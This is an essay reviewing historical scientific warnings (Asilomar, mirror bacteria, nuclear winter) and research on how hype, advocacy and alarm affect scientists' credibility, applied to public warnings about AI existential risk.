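*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the organisers' summary, recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. For minimal risk, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. For high risk, they would work behind air locks and shower on the way out. They would also use weakened bacteria and plasmids that could not survive in the wild, which the organisers considered the most important barrier. A few experiments would have to wait,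 such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The organisers admitted that their first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive" and that many of the hazards might turn out smaller than they suspected. They expected to change the precautions as evidence came in. This made the warning easier for sceptics to accept, because they could agree to the rules without agreeing that the danger was real.

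The NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines in the summer of 1976. It defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, a researcher had to use a strain so weak that only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants.

Some historians think the meeting's agenda was too narrow. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened it by setting aside biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, told Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that technical discussions dominated and that nobody gave a talk about the people the technology would affect. He says the participants started on guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability. Susan Wright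 argues in *Molecular Politics* that defining the problem as one of containment also kept scientists in control of it. In Gieryn's terms, this was boundary work. But the narrow agenda probably made the warning more credible to biologists, because they could find out within a few years whether a weakened bacterium survives in the gut.

Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements had helped Watson and Francis Crick find the structure of DNA, thought the response was too mild. He compared the people at Asilomar to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. In a 1976 letter to Science, he objected to any use of a gut bacterium and argued that nobody could recall a new form of life after its release.

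### Cambridge, Congress and the orange-eyed creature

On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, an old enemy of the university, warned that its scientists might produce an incurable disease, or "even a monster". Biologists testified on both sides, and George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, was among the opponents.

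The council asked for a three-month pause in the riskier experiments, which it later extended, and appointed a board of residents to study them. None of the residents was a molecular biologist. After more than a hundred hours of testimony and discussion, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. The council wrote these recommendations into law in February. (The National Library of Medicine's history mistakenly says that no local controls became law.) Although the debate had started with talk of monsters, the residents reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar.

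Elsewhere, the language grew still more extreme. In March 1977 protesters disrupted an Academy forum in Washington by singing "We shall not be cloned", although the experiments did not involve copying people. The National Library of Medicine partly attributes the alarm to science fiction such as Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain*. In May Vellucci asked Philip Handler, the Academy's president, to find out whether recombinant DNA research was connected to reported sightings of an orange-eyed creature in Massachusetts and a hairy nine-foot one in New Hampshire.

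Congress considered more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy's would have created a national commission with power to license the research. This proposal alarmed biologists far more than the NIH guidelines had, and they lobbied hard against it. Participants in the 1977 Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, the same annual meeting that had warned of the research's risks in 1973, wrote an open letter urging Congress not to overreact. Kennedy gave up his bill that autumn, and none of the others passed.

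By then some of the signatories wished they had put things differently or kept quiet. Cohen complained in Science in 1977 that people had taken the Berg committee's inability to rule out a danger as evidence that the danger existed. At Asilomar, Watson had already wanted to lift the pause, and in 1977 he wrote in The New Republic that the alarm had been a mistake. This is some evidence that lurid public debate makes scientists less willing to speak, but it's limited because Cohen and Watson also had a scientific reason to change their minds, and people who decide to say nothing leave no record of it.

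### The risk experiments, and what the alarm cost

British scientists had meanwhile begun testing the fears by swallowing the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and found that it usually disappeared from the gut within days. Infectious disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that researchers were unlikely to turn the strain into an epidemic pathogen by accident, because a bacterium needs many separate traits to cause an epidemic and this strain had lost several of them.

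The most direct test used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH put its DNA into *E. coli* under maximum containment and reported in 1979 that mice fed the bacteria did not become infected. Some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when injected, but far less efficiently than the virus itself. Wright thinks officials made such results sound more reassuring than they were, and that commercial interest also sped up the change in policy. Still, decades of routine use of recombinant DNA since then have produced no epidemic.

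The NIH first relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and did so repeatedly afterwards. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

The rules hampered some research while they were in force. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard took its work on the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British germ-warfare laboratory, to find a room that met the P4 standard. Contamination ruined the experiment. The rival team at Genentech, a company Boyer had co-founded, succeeded first. It had built its insulin gene from chemicals, and the rules were more lenient toward synthetic genes.

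But recombinant DNA research did very well. Berg and Gilbert shared the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and American regulators approved insulin from bacteria in 1982. Berg later suggested that the field might owe much of its success to that early caution, though this is hard to test because a technique that makes insulin would have attracted money anyway. The episode does show that a frightening public debate need not ruin a field that produces results. Research on the danger did less well, because few biologists saw much reason to continue it once the tests came back.

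### Thirty-eight scientists against mirror bacteria

Biologists issued a far more extreme warning, about mirror bacteria, in December 2024. Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they come in left- and right-handed versions, like gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would have all these molecules reversed.

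Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that a mirror bacterium would work just as well as its natural twin if somebody assembled one. It could find food, because *E. coli* and many other bacteria grow on nutrients that have no handedness. But immune systems rely on chiral molecules to recognise and respond to invaders, and experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror one, and many predators might be unable to digest it. They could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans".

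They doubted that safeguards would help. A designer could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but somebody else could easily remove that dependence. They therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, that funders refuse to pay for attempts, and that governments consider controls on a few key components, such as a complete mirror genome. They wanted no new restrictions on most mirror molecules, which are promising as long-lasting drugs.

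In this scenario, as in grey goo, something people made copies itself and spreads, and nothing in nature can stop it. But the scientists presented it very differently. They put the capability at least a decade away, called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and asked for counter-arguments. A separate 299-page technical report set out the evidence and, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, served "to legitimize their worries".

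The 38 authors came from ten countries and included two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter. Some of them had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that in 2019 the National Science Foundation gave some of them three million dollars to design and build mirror cells and use them safely. Most of the 38 say they were sceptical of the danger at first.

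The scientists changed their minds in private. Ornes traces the warning to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funds work on AI risk. Its biosecurity staff had wondered about mirror life, and in 2019 it began to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who looked into the question. In February 2022 Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman then asked leading immunologists and ecologists to look for a flaw. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, assumed that mammals could make antibodies against any shape, until he saw that the receptors immune cells use earlier, to detect and grab a microbe, were chiral too. The group briefed the White House, the British government and the United Nations before publishing. Open Philanthropy's ties to effective altruism, which some AI researchers distrust, don't seem to have hurt the warning's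 credibility much, perhaps because leaders of the field signed it.

James Smith's *Opening remarks* (2025) to a National Academies workshop quotes a 1992 letter to *Science* in which two chemists warned that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". Although they were academics writing calmly in *Science*, almost nobody followed up the warning. Relman says the danger seemed purely theoretical then. By 2024, chemists could make large mirror proteins, other laboratories were making progress towards building ordinary cells from scratch, and 299 pages of argument supported the warning.

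### The reception in 2025 and 2026

Funders and official bodies responded quickly. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to them. Two of the signatories wrote for Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research with that goal had stopped. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that Britain's main public research funder took the smaller step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

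Some of this uptake was the signatories' own work. Eleven of them advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) accept the expert assessment as reason enough to plan. One co-author, Matthew Nicotra, had signed the warning. Official concern therefore shows that the warning has influence, but adds little independent evidence that the danger is real.

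Other scientists disagreed from the start. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said that mirror bacteria would compete poorly and that the proposal was "like banning the transistor because you're worried about cybercrime 30 years down the road". In 2026 he put the threat at "position 382" on his list of dangers to humanity, though he wanted the discussion to continue.

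The most detailed published dissent is by Ting Zhu (2025), in Nature, who runs a laboratory in Hangzhou that makes mirror molecules. His group took nearly four years to synthesise one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and since 2016 it has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins. A bacterium needs hundreds or thousands of such components, and nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary cell from its parts. Zhu would wait until scientists can do that before restricting research. He agrees that people should not make dangerous organisms, and calls a ban on creating them uncontroversial.

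Zhu and the signatories disagree mainly about the ribosome. Kate Adamala, the warning's first author, would stop at a mirror ribosome, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly easy. Zhu wants a mirror ribosome to produce drugs. The signatories asked most biologists to give up something they were never going to attempt, and the most detailed objections came from Zhu, whose work is close to the proposed limit. He may still be right, as he also knows better than most how hard the chemistry is.

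Researchers can test part of the danger without building anything dangerous, because an ordinary bacterium on mirror-image food is in the same position as a mirror bacterium on ordinary food. In slides for the National Academies, a critic reported that a soil bacterium, *Acinetobacter baylyi*, had a "huge growth defect" when tested this way. The critic called the example extreme, and it doesn't address the point about nutrients with no handedness. The critic also argued that many single-celled predators eat whatever they meet, and that the probability of catastrophe is "much lower than has been argued". But no feeding experiment of this kind can show how a mirror bacterium would fare in a living animal or a forest.

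*Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' summary of the September 2025 workshop, records the view that "significant evidence to inform threat assessments is lacking". Participants called for research to narrow the differences between experts. Nobody there had to argue that the subject was fit for scientists to discuss.

Popular coverage of mirror life has become as dramatic as anything about grey goo. Nield (2026) reported on a possible detection method under the headline *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, and Futurism ran an article called *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. When Cara (2026) asked several experts *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, one was "terrified" and another answered "Not at all". *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), however, quotes John Glass, a signatory who builds synthetic cells, as saying that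 "pretty much everyone" agrees mirror life is a very bad idea. Journalists chose whom to quote, so these comments show the range of opinion among scientists but not how common each view is. There is no clear sign so far that the headlines have damaged the warning's standing, but the latest of these judgments came less than two years after the warning.

### The three warnings compared

| | Molecular nanotechnology | Recombinant DNA | Mirror bacteria |
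|---|---|---|---|
| **Speaker** | An engineer from outside chemistry | Biologists who did the experiments | 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror cells |
| **First venue** | Popular book, 1986 | Letters to the Academy and Science, 1973–74 | Science, 2024, after a brief letter there in 1992 |
| **Technical backing** | One early paper; full calculations in 1992 | Working technique, but few data on hazards | 299-page report |
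| **Testability** | No decisive experiment within reach | Good, within about five years | Partial, without building the organism |
| **Request** | Prepare for the technology; from others, a halt | Defer two types of experiment for a time | Never build it; consider limits on key components |
| **Outcome** | Chemists kept the name and excluded the advocates | Pause, rules, then relaxation; the field grew | Funders withdrew; argument over components continues |

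A natural reading of the table is that scientists listen to insiders who publish in a journal but not to an outsider with a popular book. Mirror bacteria are the better evidence, since the scenario is about as frightening as grey goo and senior biologists still took it seriously at once. Technical backing seems to matter less consistently. The Berg committee had almost no data on the hazards but still persuaded laboratories everywhere to stop, probably because its readers could see that the experiments were possible.

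A rival explanation is that scientists took the biologists' warnings more seriously because the dangers were more plausible. Chemists thought molecular assemblers were impossible. Biologists had already made recombinant DNA, and even sceptics about mirror bacteria mostly doubt how soon anyone could build one and how well it would survive. How much scientists were asked to give up could also explain a good deal. The Berg committee wanted a delay, and the 2024 warning called on biologists to abandon a project that hardly anyone was pursuing. Computer scientists would have to give up much more if work on more capable AI systems were halted.

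Three cases can't separate these explanations, because the speaker, the venue, the plausibility of the claim and the size of the request all changed together. The 1992 letter also suggests the sample is skewed, because calm warnings that everyone ignores rarely become case studies. None of the three began with leading insiders going straight to the public with a dramatic message about a technology they were already building, as several prominent AI researchers have done.

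## What studies of hype, advocacy and alarm in other sciences show

The cases of grey goo, Asilomar and mirror bacteria differed in more than the wording of the warnings. Experiments can isolate the effect of wording, but nearly all of them test members of the public. Scientists also need credibility with funders and with the peers who review their papers and make appointments. The worry about AI safety's reputation is mainly about peers, so experiments on the public are relevant only if computer scientists react roughly as other people do.

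### Promises, warnings and money

Sociologists of expectations study how talk about the future shapes present research, an approach Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) set out in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. A new technology usually has no product and no customers, so its advocates try to attract money, staff and political support by describing what it will do. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most at this stage, when nobody has shown a practical use but investors have to keep paying.

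When researchers win funding by promising a cure, their funders expect one, and the researchers plan their work around delivering it. Rival fields want the same money, so each has a reason to promise a little more than the last. A field can then make respectable progress and still disappoint, because people compare its results with the promise rather than with what was known before. Members of the University of York's Expectations Network describe early hype as often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes".

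Warnings attract money in much the same way, but when people heed a warning and nothing terrible happens, onlookers often can't tell whether the precautions worked or the danger never existed. To fix the year 2000 bug, programmers spent years repairing software that stored the year as two digits. Little went wrong when the date changed, and many people decided that the alarm had been a hoax.

Disappointment doesn't always turn funders against a field. It did in AI in 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and most British universities lost their public funding for AI research. Governments kept funding genetics, however, as its advocates promised gene therapy, then tests for disease-risk genes, then personalised medicine. Nik Brown describes people in biotechnology as "buffeted between cycles of hype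 and disappointment", but if the hype keeps coming back, the penalty for it can't be very severe.

Confident claims may impress specialists less than funders. In a study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie observed that confidence in a technology is highest among people who are committed to it but don't do the research. The researchers are less confident because they know how much can go wrong. A very confident forecast might therefore persuade a minister but irritate a machine-learning professor, which is one reason not to assume that academics will react as the public does.

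Intemann also considers the audience, counting an inflated promise as hype only if it undermines the goals of science communication in that setting. A speaker can do this without saying anything false, for instance by leaving out obstacles. On this account, the same rosy forecast might be hype in a grant application, where the funder needs realistic odds, but harmless at a school science fair, where the aim is mainly to make children curious.

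Universities themselves produce a good deal of the exaggeration about research. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the health research they described, and found that 40% gave more direct advice than the paper did and 33% made a stronger claim about cause and effect. Brigitte Nerlich had asked in a 2012 blog post whether hype was losing science the public's trust, but Sumner's team measured how often exaggeration occurs, not its effect on trust.

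### Advocacy and the public's trust

Experiments on trust have mostly concerned climate scientists who take a public stand. The best known, published in 2017 by John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University, had 1,235 American participants, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. Each participant read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work, as a co-author explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*

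The post came in six versions. In the mildest, Wilson reported a recent finding, and in others he discussed risks, called for action in general or recommended a particular policy. His credibility fell in only one version, where he recommended building more nuclear power stations, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that the drop was slight. It did not fall even when he recommended limiting carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations.

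Kotcher's team suspected that a scientist's credibility depends more on which cause they advocate than on whether they advocate at all. The team compared only two specific policies, but *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment that supports the same conclusion. Climate scientists gained credibility when they wrote opinion pieces suggesting education campaigns, but not when they recommended regulation. A demand to halt work on more capable AI systems is specific and contested, so it probably resembles the nuclear recommendation more than it resembles a general call for action.

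In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), the publisher's press release, the climate scientist Simon Donner warned colleagues not to mistake the result for "a green light". His caution was reasonable because readers saw only a post announcing an interview, not the interview itself, and they rated all six versions as more scientific than political. Conservatives also found Wilson less credible whatever he wrote.

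Wilson stayed calm throughout, so none of this tests alarm. Van Eck and van der Meer (2025) came much closer to the question about framing in *Narratives of hope and concern?* by varying his tone. They gave 882 Americans a blog post by Wilson, now a professor, who was optimistic, pessimistic or neutral about the planet's future. The pessimistic Wilson wrote "I am extremely scared", while the neutral one wrote that "the question is whether we can mitigate" the dangers. Wilson also either told a story about his family in a heatwave or described a heatwave factually. Neither the emotion nor the story significantly reduced his credibility, and a story that matched the emotion could raise it.

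That is fairly good evidence that the American public tolerates a frightened scientist. It is weaker evidence about peers, partly because the experimenters' credibility scale averaged ratings of Wilson's competence and expertise with ratings of how sincere, sensitive and concerned about society he seemed. A frightened man can seem caring, and in the average that could make up for a loss of the apparent expertise that a reviewer cares about when deciding whether to accept a paper.

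In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern among 996 Dutch adults, who read a text about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version the scientist stuck to the facts, and in the other he said what he had done in his own garden and told everyone to "get rid of those garden tiles!" The researchers had predicted no difference, but readers found the advocate more credible overall because he seemed more sensitive and more caring about society. However, he did not convince more of them that they should act. The study also covered only garden tiles, which are among the least controversial topics in climate policy.

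Activism such as marching or getting arrested seems to hurt scientists' credibility a little more. In Thürmer's first study, 491 Americans read profiles of two environmental scientists and judged the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical than the one who gave public lectures, though no less persuasive. The effect was about 0.15 of a standard deviation. In the second study, with 636 people, a scientist who took part in civil disobedience also lowered trust in the whole research field. Each participant judged both scientists, which makes small differences easier to detect than in ordinary life. The activist in the first study also said there was no strong divide between "my research world and my activist world", and participants may have objected to that statement rather than to the rallies.

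In a larger test with 2,856 Americans, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found that a scientist who joined a protest against oil and gas drilling was no less credible than one who only endorsed it. The study did not include a scientist who stayed out of politics for comparison. The protest also did not change support for drilling.

Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026) reviewed this literature in *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* and concluded that the effects of advocacy depend on the advocate, the audience and the political setting. According to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, they found no consistent evidence that advocacy harms or helps credibility, and the effects that do appear are modest. Their review is narrative, so it gives no pooled estimate.

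Partisan statements by institutions look riskier. Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* describes three experiments with 6,281 participants. Those who read a scientific journal's endorsement of a presidential candidate reported less trust in science as an institution than those who read a neutral description of the journal. Pielke is a critic of such endorsements, and warnings about AI don't involve endorsing a party, though they might come to.

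Lay readers mostly can't check what a climate scientist says, so they have to judge the scientist. Computer scientists can check at least part of a claim about AI, and they may have built the systems it describes. An emotional tone could matter less to them than to the public because they look at the argument, but it could also matter more because they were trained to expect restraint.

### Dire messages and disbelief

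An audience can trust a scientist and still reject the message. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, argued that dire climate warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the warning. Their evidence came from two small experiments. In the first, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, 97 Berkeley undergraduates reported how strongly they believed in a just world, then read an article on global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Those who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical after reading the apocalyptic ending.

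Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that in the other experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences before answering questions about the climate. Half were given sentences to strengthen their belief in a just world, such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and half were given sentences to weaken it. With just over twenty people in each group, only a large effect would have shown up reliably.

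The two men later helped to re-examine their own result. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, called the original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people. They also gave a more careful description of the finding, which was that dire messages had increased scepticism when they made the problem look unsolvable but reduced it when they came with a solution. If that is right, hopelessness causes the scepticism, and a frightening account of AI that ended with a research programme might not backfire.

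*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) first reports five replication studies of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 people, which found limited evidence that the strategies are persuasive. It then tests the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes by between one and four percentage points, and the effects differed little between Republicans and Democrats. None increased donations. These results cover many kinds of climate message, but they make it hard to believe that any short text, dire or hopeful, changes people very much.

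An earlier international experiment, with more than 59,000 participants, included a message of pure doom. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that this message raised people's willingness to share information on social media by 12%, more than any other message tested. But it reduced support for climate policy among sceptics and tree planting across the whole sample. The researchers' own account in Resilience suggests that such messages lead people to post about catastrophe and do little else. Alarm can therefore spread a message while losing support among people who already doubted it, who in the case of AI risk would include many computer scientists. The effect on academics may differ, though, because a professor who has followed the subject for years has firmer views than someone who reads one paragraph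 in an online survey.

Failed predictions might damage credibility more than tone does. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021), at Carnegie Mellon University, collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse made since 1970 and found that the dates for 48 of them had already passed. They argued that repeated failures weaken trust in later warnings. That is plausible, but they did not measure how anyone responded to the predictions.

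### Radical flanks

A movement's extremists may increase or reduce support for its moderates, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. The extremists might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look unreasonable. For AI risk, the moderates would be university alignment researchers, and the radical flank would be writers who say everyone will die unless governments stop the technology.

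Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and the other on climate. They varied tactics and aims separately, which earlier researchers had not tried. In the climate experiment, participants first read about a group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. The group either held peaceful marches, or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

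Average support for the moderates was 73 out of 100 when the first group was violent and 69 when it was peaceful. Violence also made people slightly more willing to act on the moderates' behalf, and it didn't reduce support for climate policy in general. A radical aim had no significant effect on how people saw the moderates, but it reduced support for the first group. In the animal rights experiment, that support dropped from 4.5 to 2.5 when the group wanted to end all use of animals rather than improve their treatment, a bigger drop than violent tactics caused.

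Most people who warn of AI catastrophe have radical aims but ordinary tactics, such as writing books, giving interviews and signing letters. Going by these results, they would make themselves unpopular and make no difference to the alignment researchers. A fair objection is that rhetoric can be a tactic too. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property, and reports three experiments in which such tactics reduced support for the cause itself.

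Simpson and colleagues also concede that their design favours the helpful effect. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which invites comparison. After a longer gap, they might have remembered only that animal activists or climate activists were violent. Opponents can also persuade the public that the two groups are the same. That is a serious problem for alignment researchers, because many share funders, conferences and friends with the people who give the most alarming interviews, and computer scientists may know this.

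The sociologist Herbert Haines (1984) examined the income of American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970 and found that moderate groups received more outside money as black activism became more radical. White donors apparently preferred to support the moderates. The timing fits a helpful flank effect, but other events of the 1960s also changed donors' minds, and the donors weren't judging research.

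### Popularisers and their colleagues

Climate scientists distinguish two kinds of credibility. In interviews with 47 of them for *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, Messling and colleagues (2025) found a fear that advocacy will undermine the public's trust in science, and a separate fear that other scientists will doubt an advocate's ability to produce objective knowledge. The experiments above mostly address the public's trust, and are fairly reassuring about it.

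Scientists often use the term "Sagan effect" for the belief that popularising science turns colleagues against a scientist and harms their career. It is named after the astronomer Carl Sagan, who presented the television series *Cosmos* in 1980. Harvard refused Sagan tenure in 1968, and in 1992 members of the National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting him. Two years later the Academy gave him a medal for his service to the public. Sagan had published hundreds of scientific papers, so the usual suspicion that popularisers have given up research was wrong in his case. But Harvard turned him down 12 years before *Cosmos*, and his case alone can't show what happens to popularisers in general.

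*Scientists who engage with society perform better academically* (Pablo Jensen and colleagues, 2008) used the annual reports of several thousand researchers at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, to see who gave public lectures, appeared in the media or worked with schools, and compared these activities with publication records and promotions. The researchers who popularised their work were more productive and more cited than their colleagues, and popularising had almost no effect, good or bad, on promotion.

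Jensen's results are the most direct evidence on peers, and they count against the general form of the Sagan effect, but they don't settle the matter for AI risk. CNRS researchers hold permanent posts, so the data can't show a penalty that falls on people before they are hired. Journalists and museums may also invite scientists who are already successful, which would hide a small penalty. Most importantly, a physicist who gives a school talk on black holes isn't telling other physicists that their work might kill everyone. A computer scientist could reasonably conclude from these results that it is safe to explain machine learning on the radio, but not that it is safe to predict extinction there.

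### Nuclear winter

Sagan's most alarming claim was a harder test of his reputation. On 30 October 1983, he told the millions of readers of Parade, a magazine distributed with American Sunday newspapers, that a nuclear war could make the world cold and dark. The scientific paper behind the article came out in *Science* nearly eight weeks later, on 23 December. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan wrote the paper, which soon became known by their initials, TTAPS.

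They argued that burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would absorb sunlight and leave the ground dark and cold. Rain would not wash it out quickly, because much of it would be above the clouds. They calculated the cooling with a model of a single column of air, which had no winds, seasons or oceans. In many of their scenarios for a war of several thousand megatons, temperatures inland fell to between −15 and −25 °C.

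Critics objected that Sagan had presented nuclear winter to the public in Parade before the TTAPS paper was in print. Russell Seitz, then at Harvard, portrayed the work in 1986 as a publicity campaign that had run ahead of the science. The novelist Michael Crichton repeated the charge in a 2003 lecture, saying that this was "the way products are sold". Sagan had also drawn political conclusions at once, arguing in Foreign Affairs for very deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. The complaint about Parade was partly unfair, because other experts had examined the work before the public heard about it. Paul Crutzen and John Birks had published on smoke from nuclear fires in 1982, and about a hundred scientists had reviewed the TTAPS results at a private meeting in April 1983.

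The appearance of the nuclear winter hypothesis in Parade, a Sunday magazine, did not lead other scientists to dismiss it. The National Research Council reviewed it and concluded by the end of 1984 that severe effects were possible, though very uncertain. Other researchers then improved the model, and in 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that heat from the oceans and the movement of air would make the cooling much milder, more like a "nuclear autumn", although it could still ruin harvests. This was an ordinary scientific correction that would have been needed without the Parade article, but the early publicity made it easier for opponents to present it as a debunking.

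In 1991, as Iraqi forces prepared to burn Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of South Asia. The wells burned for months and darkened the sky over the Gulf, but little of the smoke reached the upper atmosphere, and harvests didn't suffer. Sagan later admitted the mistake in print. Critics still cite it against nuclear winter, although burning oil wells and burning cities send up smoke somewhat differently.

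The nuclear winter finding later regained scientific support. Alan Robock and colleagues (2007) ran a modern climate model with oceans and a full atmosphere, and again found that a large nuclear war would cause years of severe cooling. A Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner (2018) disagreed about the effects of a smaller war between India and Pakistan, because its simulated fires sent much less soot high into the atmosphere. The argument is now mostly about how much soot burning cities would produce and where it would go. Both sides publish in good journals, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Robock and Toon's research about three million dollars.

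Nuclear winter is therefore close to the case that the other histories lack, a plausible claim that prominent scientists presented dramatically to the public. Atmospheric scientists kept debating it, which suggests that drama alone is not enough to make a field disreputable. Some of them argued bitterly, though Cold War politics makes it hard to say how much of the bitterness came from the claim's appearance in Parade magazine. They could also make progress because anyone with a better climate model could simulate the war's effects again. Computer scientists have no comparable model of how an AI system would escape control, so doubts about the way a warning reached the public may last longer in their field.

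## Whether dramatic accounts bring people in

The claim that dramatic accounts recruit people to AI safety is mostly about careers, but nearly all the experiments measure beliefs and worries. Someone who reads a frightening book about AI may come to think catastrophe more likely and start to worry about it. They may also sign a petition, give money, or even retrain and spend years on alignment research. Beliefs are the easiest of these to change and careers the hardest, and a change in belief often leads to nothing else.

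### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

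*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave to an anonymous survey before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

Those two figures make the change look bigger than it was. Respondents chose between seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares report the midpoint of the median range, which moved from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. How far people moved depended on how much they already knew about the arguments.

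| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

These results are weak evidence that the talk won over beginners but failed with experts. Participants counted as experts based on how much they said they had heard or read about the arguments, and they didn't need to know any computer science. Someone who already knows the arguments well has little to learn from a 13-minute summary, so their estimate would probably stay the same whether they found the book convincing or absurd. The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were two people, which could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to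 appreciate the counterarguments, which is possible, but two people are too few to establish that.

The poll provides even less evidence about academics. Only eight of the 89 respondents were faculty or academic researchers, and the survey had no question about their field. The 25 respondents with any university role, including students and staff, did not differ significantly from everyone else, but only a large difference would have been detectable in a group that small.

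Most of the audience was also partly persuaded before the talk, with 93% already agreeing with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. When Harvard undergraduates answered the same question in 2024, about 40% agreed. AI improved a great deal in the two years between, which may explain part of the gap, but people who attend an evening talk about a book with that title are unlikely to be typical.

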